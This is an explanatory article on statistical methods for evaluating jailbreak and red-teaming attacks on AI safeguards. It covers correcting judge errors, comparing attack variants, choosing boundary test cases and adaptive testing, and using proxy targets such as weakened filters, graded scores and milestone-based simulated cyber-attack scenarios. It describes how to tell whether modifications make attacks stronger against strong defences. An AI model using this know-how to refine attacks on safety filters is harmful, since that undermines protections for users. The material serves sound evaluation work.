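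In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 responses, from five attacks on four models, that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so about 78% of the flagged responses were false successes. (The paper appears to attach its two percentages to the wrong groups.) Correcting for these errors considerably changed how effective some attacks looked. The judge's mistakes were especially likely to inflate the success rate of an attack that generates many responses and keeps the one a judge scores highest.

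The readers also need to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the false successes in the example, about a third of the confirmed successes would still be false.

Checking recorded successes also cannot recover the ones the judge missed. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the original attack's successes but only 40% of the modified attack's, perhaps because the modified attack produces less familiar responses. If the true rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, both attacks will have a confirmed rate of 0.08%, and the results will not show that the success rate doubled. To find the missed successes, people would have to read the responses recorded as failures, and with the original attack only about one in 5,000 of these would be a missed success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left the recorded failures unlabelled for this reason, as some of its attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

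If the attack stops as soon as the judge reports a success, a false positive can also prevent a later, real success. Checking the final response would reject the false positive, but it would not show what the remaining attempts would have produced. Checking also cannot correct for an unequal number of attempts or for goals that were acceptable to begin with.

A statistical correction is possible without reading every recorded success. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, which rearranges the equation for the recorded rate:

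estimated p = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The evaluator estimates the judge's two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor at telling successes from failures, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

When successes are rare, a small error in the FPR can greatly change the formula's numerator, even with a good judge. In the example, the original attack's recorded rate is 1.099%. With the correct FPR of 1%, the formula gives the true rate of 0.1%. If the calibration set gives an FPR of 0.9% instead, the estimate doubles to 0.2%, and at 1.1% it falls just below zero. Estimating the FPR with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 990,000 labelled failures, so it is much easier to read the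 few hundred recorded successes.

### Reporting every variant

Many attacks have adjustable settings, so each is a family of variants. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, May 2026) proposes reporting the success rate of every variant tested, along with two summaries. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the best rate minus the mean rate, divided by the best rate. It is zero if all variants do equally well and approaches one if the best is far above the average. Union Coverage is the share of goals on which at least one variant succeeded.

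They tested 36 variants of an encoding-based attack on 100 requests:

| Target model | Best variant | Mean of variants | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.94% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.08% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.69% | 0.842 | 43% |

The proposal keeps the best variant's success rate, since an attacker may choose that variant. But that rate isn't the only one that matters, because an attacker can also try several variants, which may succeed on different requests. The proposal also helps with comparing attacks, since a rate from one attack's best setting is not comparable with a rate from another attack's typical setting.

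Union Coverage gives each request 36 chances to succeed, one with each variant. The study did not compare this with 36 attempts using the best variant, so the extra coverage could come partly from repetition.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure is hard to interpret when success rates are near zero. In the earlier example of 100 useless modifications, each tried 1,000 times with a true success rate of 0.1%, the best usually succeeded at least four times. A best rate of 0.4% and a mean of 0.1% give a sensitivity of 0.75, even though all the variants are equally good. If no variant succeeds, the measure is undefined.

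### Pairing each attack with a baseline

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Each of eight models receives 264 harmful requests in their original form and again after an attack has altered them. Both conditions use the same generation settings, judge and scoring rules. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses to the original requests minus the share under attack.

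Across all models and the 11 attacks included in the results, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Each rate is a share of responses, so the larger number of attempts under attack does not inflate it. It would if a request counted as unsafe whenever any attack succeeded. The baseline shows how much of the 18.65% might have occurred without an attack. For requests about sexual content, the unsafe rate was lower under attack (17.67%) than without one (20.31%).

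Pairing controls only for what stays the same between the two conditions. An earlier version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different models, requests, attacks and judge. The new report therefore warns against treating the smaller gap as direct evidence that models have become safer. Even within one version, the judge may make different errors on altered and unaltered requests. Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, and it is unclear from the report whether they resisted the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or gave responses that the judge scored incorrectly.

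On a set of responses that people had labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of responses under attack, even if all of them were safe, and it flagged only 18.65%. Putting these figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an impossible unsafe rate of about −42%. To correct for a judge's errors, an evaluator therefore has to measure them on the kind of responses being compared, separately for each attack.

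## Which test cases reveal a small difference between two attacks?

An evaluator who needs tens of thousands of attempts to compare two attacks may be testing them on the wrong cases. In the earlier example, detecting the same modification took about 23,500 attempts per attack on a case where it raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, but only about 137 on a case where it raised the rate from 50% to 67%. Judge errors also distort the comparison less on the easier case. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures would record rates of 50.5% and 67.0% there, so the difference would be almost unchanged.

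A boundary test case is one on which the attacks being compared succeed about half the time. Fisher information, a standard statistical measure, explains why these cases are so useful and how close to one half the success rate needs to be.

### How much one attempt reveals

Fisher information measures how much an evaluator can learn about attack strength from one outcome. Let y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The logarithm of the outcome's probability is y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P), where P is the probability of success. If this logarithm changes a lot when the assumed strength changes a little, the outcome helps distinguish nearby strengths.

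On the logistic response curve, P rises with strength at a rate of aP(1 − P), where a is the steepness of the case. Differentiating the log-probability with respect to strength and simplifying gives a(y − P), the steepness times the gap between the outcome and its expected value. That gap is zero on average, so the useful quantity is the average of its square. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average squared gap is P(1 − P), and the Fisher information is therefore:

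I = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) equals 1/4 − (P − 1/2)², so it is largest when P is one half, which happens when the difficulty of the case equals the strength of the attack. The information is then a²/4, as Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) note in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. When P is 0.1%, the information is only about 0.001a². If the two cases are equally steep, one attempt at 50% therefore gives about as much information as 250 attempts at 0.1%.

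A failure on a very hard case reveals very little about an attack's strength, because a somewhat stronger or weaker attack would almost certainly have failed too. A success would be strong evidence of a strong attack, but the evaluator would see one only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Information also limits precision. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard results that information adds up over independent outcomes and that the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the total information. With a = 1, a hundred attempts with a 50% chance of success give a total information of 25, so the standard error of the strength estimate is at best 0.2. Reaching the same standard error with a 0.1% chance of success would take about 25,000 attempts.

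Steeper cases give more information, but over a narrower range of attack strength. A case with a = 2 gives four times as much information at its peak as one with a = 1. Two units of strength below the peak, it gives less (0.07 against 0.10), because its success rate has fallen to 1.8%. The steeper case is the better choice only if the evaluator knows its difficulty, relative to the attack's strength, to within about 1.7 units.

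### What a boundary case saves

The table shows the sample size needed to detect the same modification on cases of different difficulty. The modification doubles the odds of success in every case. The sample sizes come from the earlier formula, with 5% significance and 80% power.

| Original and modified success rates | Information per attempt with the original attack, as a share of the maximum | Attempts per attack |
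|---|---|---|
| 90% and 94.7% | 36% | 490 |
| 50% and 66.7% | 100% | 137 |
| 20% and 33.3% | 64% | 170 |
| 10% and 18.2% | 36% | 280 |
| 1% and 2% | 4% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.4% | 23,500 |

The best case has a difficulty midway between the strengths of the two attacks, so that one succeeds 41% of the time and the other 59%. It needs about 133 attempts per attack. The evaluator doesn't have to find that exact point, since a case with an original success rate of 20% needs only about a quarter more attempts. The main problem is success rates near zero, though rates near 100% also waste attempts.

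An evaluator can also see the saving by running each attack once on the same case and counting how often the results differ. Exactly one attack succeeds in about 0.3% of these pairs of runs on the hard case in the last row, compared with half of them on the 50% case. When the results differ, the modified attack wins two times out of three on either case. Each disagreement is therefore equally good evidence on both cases, but the evaluator sees about 170 times as many on the 50% case.

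Detecting a small gain still takes a large experiment. Even on ideally placed cases with a = 1, detecting a modification that raises the odds of success by a tenth takes about 6,900 attempts per attack, compared with 1.65 million at a success rate of 0.1%.

An evaluator needs well over a hundred different cases of about the right difficulty to detect even a doubling of an attack's odds of success against a deterministic defence.

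### Up-and-down testing

Researchers in other fields have long faced this problem, because a test of an explosive or a drug dose could give only a yes or a no. *upndown Package Vignette 1*, the documentation for a statistics package, describes a design from the Second World War that was originally meant to estimate the height from which a dropped explosive would go off half the time. The hearing researcher Georg von Békésy independently developed a nearly identical design to find the quietest sound a person can hear. *4525 Estimates of Dose Response using the Dixon Up-and-Down Method* (Minard, 2020) reports that the method is now especially common in anaesthesia research.

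*Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (Oron, 2007) explains why these researchers needed a special design. Suppose an experimenter wants to find the dose that produces a response in half of all subjects. Giving about 100 subjects the same dose measures the response rate at that dose to within ten percentage points, but shows only whether the dose is too high or too low. Dividing the subjects among many doses produces several imprecise estimates, most of them at doses far from the one the experimenter wants. A sequential design avoids both problems by using each result to choose the next dose.

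*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes a rule in which the experimenter makes the sound one step quieter after each positive response and one step louder after each negative one. Levitt recommends continuing until the direction has reversed at least six or eight times. Averaging the peaks and valleys of the sequence then gives an estimate of the level at which half the responses are positive.

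An evaluator could do the same with test cases ordered from easy to hard, moving to a harder case after a success and an easier one after a failure. Suppose the levels are one unit of difficulty apart and a = 1. If the first case is five units above the attack's strength, its success rate is only 0.7%, but four failures in a row bring the evaluator to a case with a success rate of 27%. In the long run, about 83% of attempts are on cases within one unit of the attack's strength, where the success rate is between 27% and 73%. The average attempt then gives about 80% of the maximum information, even though the evaluator never calculates information to choose a case.

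*Staircase bioassay* (1991) reports that staircase designs can estimate the 50% point to the same standard error with as few as one-fifth as many subjects as designs that fix the number of tests at each level in advance. The reduction for a particular attack would depend on how badly a fixed set of cases matched that attack's strength.

Levitt considers only one of the assumptions experimenters usually make essential to the up-and-down rule, which is that the chance of a positive response rises steadily with the stimulus level. The exact shape of the curve doesn't matter for choosing the levels. If the 50% point moves gradually during the experiment, the chosen levels move with it, which would help an evaluator if a developer were slowly changing the defence. Step size matters more, because large steps place many observations too far from the 50% point, while small ones waste attempts reaching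 it.

### Adaptive testing, step by step

The up-and-down rule uses only the latest result and the order of the cases. Computerised adaptive testing, which psychometricians developed for examinations, uses every result so far and an estimate of each question's difficulty and steepness. Spagliardi and colleagues trace the procedure to a 1984 paper by Weiss and Kingsbury. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the candidate's strength from the results so far, or from a prior guess if there are none.
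2. Choose the unused case with the highest Fisher information at that estimate.
3. Run the case and record the outcome.
4. Update the estimate, and stop if it is precise enough or the budget has run out.

Suppose an evaluator expects a new attack to have a strength of about 0, with a standard deviation of 2, and every case has a = 1. The most informative case has a difficulty of 0. If the attack fails on it, the most probable strength falls to about −1.0, so the evaluator next picks a case with that difficulty. A success on this second case raises the estimate to −0.3, and a failure on a third case of difficulty −0.3 lowers it to −0.9. After these three outcomes, the standard deviation has fallen from 2 to about 1.0. Each later outcome moves the estimate less, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 takes about 100 attempts in total.

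The evaluator can then compare two attacks by their estimated strengths. Balkır and colleagues divide the difference between the two estimates by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the estimates' standard errors. They then use the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability that one attack is really stronger. If the estimates differ by 0.69 and both standard errors are 0.2, that probability is about 99%. The two attacks can be tested on different cases, as long as the difficulties of all the cases are on the same scale.

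Oron studied model-based designs for drug trials and found them very sensitive to an unusual run of early results, so two small experiments under identical conditions could behave quite differently. He also simulated a hybrid design that followed the up-and-down rule unless the model gave strong enough evidence for overriding it. The hybrid was more robust and did moderately better than either method alone. Oron also warned that with only yes-or-no outcomes and a small sample, "the quality of information the experiment can provide is limited", and that many statisticians are too confident in their preferred design.

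### Comparing two candidates without measuring either

An evaluator who only wants to know which attack is stronger may not need to measure each one precisely. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image classifiers. An attack on a classifier changes an image slightly in some direction, meaning a particular pattern of changes to the pixels. One direction is better than another if a smaller change is enough to make the classifier give the wrong label.

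Earlier methods usually found this size by binary search, repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a leading binary-search method needed about ten queries to the classifier per direction to locate the size to within 0.001. Their own method tries both directions at the same size. If both succeed, it tries a smaller change, and if both fail, a larger one. The comparison ends when one succeeds and the other fails, without finding the exact size for either.

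The best size to try is the one at which a direction is equally likely to succeed or fail. If each of the two directions succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that exactly one succeeds is 2q(1 − q). This is the same expression as in Fisher information, apart from a constant, and it reaches its maximum of one half when q is one half. At that size, the evaluator needs two rounds on average, or four queries, before exactly one direction succeeds. In tests on six classifiers, the version that aimed for this midpoint used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison. Over a whole attack, it used 42% to 63% as many queries as the binary-search method, with about the same success rate.

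However, each comparison was less thorough. The midpoint version made less progress per round than a simpler version that always tried the middle of the remaining range, so it needed between 1% and 18% more rounds to finish. It still used fewer queries overall.

Two features of image classifiers make this easier than comparing attacks on a language model. The experimenter can freely adjust the size of the change to an image, but test cases for a language model have no equivalent setting. The classifiers also gave the same answer to the same image every time, so a single disagreement showed which direction was better at that size. When responses are random, one disagreement is weak evidence, because even if a modification doubles the odds of success, one disagreement in three will favor the unmodified attack.

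### Evidence from rankings of language models

Most of the evidence for adaptive testing in AI comes from studies that rank language models. Hofmann and colleagues used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and steepness of questions in six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training and measured how much the score moved from one point to the next, relative to its overall change. A steadily rising score gets about 1, and higher values mean more noise.

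| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, scored by accuracy | Random questions, scored by fitted strength | Adaptive questions, scored by fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the questions. When questions were chosen at random, fitting a strength helped only with small samples, and with 500 questions it was slightly noisier than plain accuracy. Item response theory had earlier been criticized for making benchmark scores less stable. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem in methods that select one fixed set of questions for every model, but not in their adaptive method.

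The most informative questions changed a lot as the models improved. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the adaptive method chose very easy questions for one model early in its training and much harder ones later. It needed about 20 questions to reach a set level of precision at the start of training, but more than 80 midway. Boundary cases for an attack would also become less informative as the attack improved. If an attack gained three units of strength, its success rate on a case with a = 1 would rise from 50% to 95%, and the case's information would fall to 18% of the maximum. The evaluator would then have to choose harder cases.

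Spagliardi and colleagues later applied the same method to the six safety benchmarks mentioned earlier. They measured how well a small set of items reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items were enough for a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random items.

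| Benchmark | Total items | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Correlation with that many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000 items) |

Where the adaptive method reached 0.90, it needed between 80% and 99.9% fewer items than the full benchmark. Those savings are less impressive when compared with random selection. On AIR-Bench, random selection was about as good from around 50 items, less than 1% of the benchmark. On HarmBench, it was as good from the start. On SafetyBench, random selection was much better. It reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method reached only 0.82 with 3,000.

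Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive selection to help most on benchmarks where a few items were much steeper than the rest. Some results fit this, but SafetyBench had one of the widest spreads in steepness, while SimpleSafety had the narrowest and still benefited. An evaluator therefore cannot be sure that choosing cases by information will beat choosing them at random, and should include a random set for comparison.

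The studies ranked models, so using these methods to compare attacks is an inference. A modified attack is usually much closer to the original than two models in a ranking are to each other, and a rank correlation falls only slightly when neighbours are in the wrong order. With ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94 if every neighbouring pair (first and second, third and fourth, and so on) were swapped. A correlation of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that a method can detect small differences. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, February 2026) provides more direct support. It identifies judging whether a modification helps as the core difficulty in improving attacks on strong defences, and reports that well-chosen test points made progress measurable from one-bit answers.

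Krumdick and colleagues show that the usual selection rule is no longer the best if an attack has several strengths rather than one. Fisher information is then a matrix, and choosing the case with the largest total doesn't necessarily minimise the uncertainty. They instead choose the items that most reduce the uncertainty of their predictions for the tasks they care about. After 16 items, they could predict a model's scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. An evaluator who cares about particular goals could choose test cases the same way, but would first need results from many attacks to learn which cases are related.

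### Finding cases of the right difficulty

An evaluator has to know how difficult each case is before choosing the best ones, which usually means running many other candidates on all the cases. Balkır and colleagues calculate the difficulty of an item as ln((1 − p̂)/p̂), where p̂ is its average score across those candidates. The extra runs might be worthwhile for an evaluator who tests hundreds of modifications on the same cases, but not for one who tests only a few.

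Rough knowledge is often enough, though. A case with a success rate of 30% gives 84% of the maximum information, and the up-and-down rule needs only a rough ordering from easy to hard. The evaluator can also screen cases by running the original attack ten times on each and keeping those with three to seven successes, which are probably useful. A case with a true success rate of 50% passes this screen 89% of the time, compared with only about 1% for a case with a true rate of 5%.

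Screening cannot help if no case in the pool is easy enough. When every earlier attack has failed on a case, p̂ is zero and the formula gives an infinite difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues describe the same limit for benchmark questions that none of their 102 models answered correctly. The fitted model gives all those questions the same maximum difficulty, so it cannot distinguish the slightly hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. Against a very strong defence, earlier attacks could have failed on every real test case. The evaluator would then have to look for boundary cases on an easier substitute.

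### Cases that only looked informative

Screening each case with only a few attempts creates another problem. An evaluator who keeps the cases with mixed results will also keep some hard ones on which the attack was lucky. When the evaluator tests these cases again, their measured success rate will usually fall towards its true value, an effect known as regression to the mean.

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success on each of 50 useful cases and a 2% chance on each of 950 hard ones. The evaluator makes two attempts on each case and keeps those with one success and one failure. On average, this selects 25 useful cases and 37 hard ones, because there are so many more hard cases to select from. The selected cases have a success rate of exactly 50% in the screening attempts, but it would be about 21% in new attempts.

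This can bias a comparison as well as waste attempts. If the evaluator compared the original attack's screening results with new results for a modification that had no effect, the modification would appear to reduce the success rate from 50% to 21%. The evaluator would make the opposite mistake by keeping only cases where the modified attack succeeded and the original failed, then counting those results as evidence, because the modified attack would win every time whether or not it was better.

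Testing both attacks afresh on the selected cases removes the bias, as it does when choosing among candidate attacks. A second round of screening removes most of the hard cases. In the example, if the evaluator made ten more attempts on each of the 62 selected cases and kept those with three to seven successes, about 22 useful cases and almost no hard ones would remain. The two rounds would take about 2,600 attempts. They would also discard more than half of the useful cases, which is a serious drawback if the defence is deterministic and the evaluator needs many distinct cases.

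### Unstable estimates at the extremes

The formula for Fisher information uses estimates of strength and difficulty, and errors in these estimates matter much more for some cases than for others. If the evaluator thinks a case with a = 1 is perfectly matched to an attack but is wrong by one unit, the true information is 21% below the maximum. If the case is far too hard for the attack, a one-unit error changes the information by a factor of about 2.7. A ranking of very hard cases by information may therefore mostly reflect estimation errors.

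Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, measured this instability on data from 12 language models and 29,309 benchmark questions. When he calculated information from the single best estimate of each question's difficulty, it was almost zero for 70% of questions at the strength of the weakest model, 44% at the strength of a model in the middle, and 88% at the strength of the strongest. When he instead averaged the information over each question's plausible difficulties, the shares for the weakest and strongest models fell to 9% and 7%.

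The averaging allows for the possibility that a question is easier or harder than it seems, so the evaluator doesn't discard it because of one poor estimate, though it doesn't make the question any more informative. This makes most sense for questions with few or no recorded successes, because their difficulty is least certain.

The study offers only weak evidence that the averaged measure selects better questions. The averaged measure recovered the full ranking more accurately than the single-estimate measure in eight of ten comparisons, but neither measure was reliably better than random selection. Mandujano Reyes suggests that the test was too easy, because the ranking to be recovered came from the same fitted model and random questions already reproduced it well. He also found that only two of the 66 pairs of models were clearly distinguishable once he allowed for uncertainty. The full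 ranking was therefore a doubtful standard to test against.

### What a success rate on chosen cases means

A success rate on boundary cases does not measure how well the attack works against the real target, because the evaluator chose cases where the attack would succeed about half the time. A much weaker attack could reach the same rate on easier cases. With fully adaptive testing, almost every attack has a success rate near 50%. The evaluator should therefore report either the estimated difference in strength or the success rates of both attacks on the same cases, and explain how the cases were chosen.

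Converting a gain in strength into a success rate on the real target also requires knowing how steep the response curve is. Attempts at exactly the 50% point give no information about steepness, because the curve passes through 50% there however steep it is. To estimate both the midpoint and the steepness, Levitt recommends placing observations on both sides of the midpoint. In his example, which uses a slightly different S-shaped curve, observations at the 16% and 84% points give about 70% of the maximum precision for both the midpoint and the spread of the curve.

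If the curve for the real target were half as steep as the curve for the boundary cases, a modification that doubled the odds of success on the boundary cases would raise the odds on the real target by only about 41%. If the modification exploited a feature that only the boundary cases share, the odds on the real target might not rise at all.

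## What can stand in for a target that almost never yields?

When attacks fail on every available test case, the evaluator can measure progress on a proxy target, an easier or graded substitute for the real one. The four main kinds of proxy require different access to the system.

| Proxy | What changes | What stays the same | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score | The scale used to score each attempt | Attack, defence and goal | The system's internal scores, or only its answers if a judge grades them |
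| Weakened defence | The strength of the defence | Attack and goal | Control over the defence, or a stand-in model to run |
| Easier goal or milestone | What counts as success | Attack and defence | Answers, and for milestones a view of the intermediate results |
| Smaller demand on the attacker | The limit the attacker must respect | Defence and goal | Answers, though scores or weights make the search faster |

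### A graded score in place of pass or fail

Many defences calculate a number before they give a yes or a no. An image classifier, for example, gives every label a score and reports the label with the highest one. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, so an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. If a modification reduces the margin from 4 to 3, the classifier still gives the right label, but an evaluator who can see the scores knows that the attack came closer. The loss, which training tries to minimise, can serve the same purpose because it rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label.

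Suppose a filter gives each input a suspicion score and blocks anything that scores 50 or more. The original attack's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 0.13% of inputs get through. A modification lowers every score by 2 points, which raises the success rate to about 0.26%. An evaluator who sees only whether each input was blocked needs about 21,000 attempts per attack to detect the improvement, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. An evaluator who sees the scores can compare their means instead, which takes about 390 attempts per attack.

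A graded score can also be less noisy than a pass or fail with the same average. Balkır and colleagues measured this with k, the variance of the graded scores divided by the variance that yes-or-no outcomes would have. k was below one half for eight of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method they studied, so in those eight, each graded score gave more than twice as much information as a pass or fail.

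The information in one score can be approximated as μ(1 − μ)/k, where μ is the expected score, so it shrinks towards zero as μ does. Halving the noise doesn't help much if nearly every attempt scores zero. The suspicion score works well because it varies among failed attempts.

### Rubric scores and the refusal floor

An evaluator who sees only a language model's answers can ask a judge to grade them with a rubric. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced one that researchers still used in 2026. The judge, itself a language model, decides whether the response refused the request, and rates how specific and how convincing it was from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates:

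score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues write the second part of the formula as (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c are the original ratings for specificity and convincingness. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, and one rated 1 for both scores zero.

Every refusal also scores zero because its first factor is zero, so if a safeguard refuses 999 of 1,000 attempts, at least 999 of the scores are zero. The rubric separates vague answers from detailed ones, but it doesn't show how close an attack came to preventing a refusal.

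The rubric's detailed instructions put more responses at this floor. Under the version reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), the judge must count a response as a refusal if it gives no specific information that would help with the request. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the rubric to models that write out their reasoning before answering, but shows the judge only the request and the final response. Signs in the reasoning that the model almost complied therefore cannot raise the score.

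Rubric scores do help when two attacks get answers about equally often but the answers differ in quality. Suppose a model answers 1% of the time under either attack, but its answers score 0.25 on average with the original attack and 0.5 with the modified one, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A judge that recorded only whether the model refused would give both attacks the same rate, however many attempts the evaluator made. The average rubric scores, with refusals included, are 0.0025 and 0.005. Telling them apart takes about 4,900 attempts per attack, of which about 4,850 end in a refusal.

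Souly and colleagues checked their rubric against the median ratings of five people on 1,361 responses. Its ranking of 17 attacks correlated at 0.85 with the human ranking, while the ranking from searching for refusal phrases correlated at −0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric's average error was 0.077 over all responses, but 0.196 on those that people had scored above zero. A classifier that gave only a yes or a no did not do much worse on these, with an error of 0.239. The rubric's overall accuracy therefore comes largely from recognising useless responses, and its scores for the rest are less reliable.

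Evaluators can also lose a score's gradations by converting it back to pass or fail. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, and three of their eight attacks then had a success rate of zero on Llama 2. The same three attacks had success rates of 0%, 4% and 66% under the judge that looked for refusal phrases. That judge also passes useless responses, so these differences may have little to do with attack strength.

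### A weakened defence

When Souly and colleagues collected responses for their human ratings, few of the attacks worked on their first three models. They added a fourth, whose developers had trained it to remove its safeguards, so that the raters would see a wider range of responses. Using a model with weaker safeguards can also help an evaluator compare attacks. Cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, have used a more systematic version of this approach for decades.

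The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that scrambles data by repeating a step called a round 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on the length of the secret key. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds because nobody has a practical way to recover the key from the full cipher. They keep the design of each round, the key length and the goal the same. An attack counts as a break if it takes less work than trying every key, which for a 128-bit key means 2¹²⁸ encryptions.

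In *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Mouha (2021) describes it as standard practice to build on attacks on versions of a cipher with fewer rounds. He defines a cipher's security margin as the number of rounds it has beyond those needed to resist the best-known attacks. He also cautions that no single figure can measure a cipher's security.

The table shows the record of attacks on AES with a 128-bit key. The attacks up to 2000 come from a list in *A possible intrinsic weakness of AES and other cryptosystems* (2010). The later ones come from *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Jean, Derbez and Fouque, 2012), including that paper's own attack in the last row.

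| Year | Rounds broken, out of 10 | Approximate work, in encryptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 6 | 2⁷² |
| 2000 | 6 | 2⁴⁴ |
| 2000 | 7 | 2¹²⁰ |
| 2008 | 7 | 2¹¹⁷ |
| 2010 | 7 | 2¹¹⁰ |
| 2012 | 7 | 2⁹⁹ |

The number of broken rounds stayed at seven from 2000 to 2021, but the work needed to break them fell by a factor of 2²¹, or about two million, to the 2⁹⁹ encryptions given in Mouha's 2021 review. Counting only broken rounds would miss this progress, so cryptanalysts report both numbers. The comparison is approximate because the attacks also differ in how much data and memory they use; the seven-round attack from 2000 needed almost every possible input to the cipher.

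Cryptanalysts have also found attacks on all ten rounds that take about 2¹²⁶ encryptions, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. Mouha explains that these attacks still search all the keys but compute only some of the rounds for each one, so they can save only a small constant factor. If progress were measured by the number of rounds broken, these attacks would count as a complete break of the cipher.

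Cryptographers still use this method. *Cryptanalysis of Gleeok-128* (2025) reports attacks on seven and eight rounds of a newer cipher, and the eight-round attack requires every possible input.

The closest parallel in AI is a detection threshold. In the earlier example, the filter blocked inputs that scored 50 or more. If the developer tested a version that blocked only scores of 80 or more, the original attack would succeed 50% of the time and the modified one about 58%. Detecting the difference would take about 620 attempts per attack, compared with 21,000 at the real threshold. This test is less efficient than comparing the scores themselves, but the evaluator only needs to know whether each attempt was blocked. The developer would normally have to provide the weaker version, since outsiders can rarely change the threshold.

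An evaluator without that access can use a smaller model as a stand-in, preferably one whose weights are available. The same attacks and test cases may produce enough successes on it for a comparison. But a small language model is not part of a larger one in the way that seven-round AES is part of the full cipher, and it may refuse for different reasons.

No computer could run an attack that needs 2⁹⁹ encryptions, so cryptanalysts calculate that number without running the attack. An evaluator has no comparable theory for a language model and has to run the attacks, so the weakened defence must be weak enough for them to succeed fairly often.

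### Easier goals and milestones

When almost every attempt at the real goal fails, the success rate barely separates a slightly better attack from a worse one. An evaluator can arrange goals in order of difficulty, from one that almost any attack achieves up to the real one, and record the success rate on each while keeping the attack and the defence the same. If the steps are small enough, at least one goal should be a boundary case, which the attack achieves on some attempts but not others. The easier goals also need to be difficult for the same reason as the real one, so that they test the same ability.

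Long tasks already contain intermediate goals, or milestones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that pass-or-fail scoring counts an AI agent that completes eight of ten subtasks as a failure, the same as an agent that completes one. It proposes adding up the completed subtasks, weighted by importance, and using the total as the main measure when the rate of full success is near zero.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours, and the other is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. None of the models completed the 32-step attack, so their success rates on it would all have been zero. Measuring partial progress still showed that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing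 power the models used during the test.

In April 2026, AISI reported the first full completions of the 32-step attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Estimating a small success rate from milestones

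Milestones can also provide an estimate of the success rate on the whole task. Phuong and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024. If an agent has to pass n milestones in a fixed order, the chance of completing the task is a product:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of passing a milestone after passing the one before it. To estimate a later factor, the evaluator starts the agent partway through the task, as if it had already passed the earlier milestones. The starting point can be a solution written by a person or one the agent produced in an earlier attempt. Starting partway requires control over the test environment as well as access to the agent's results.

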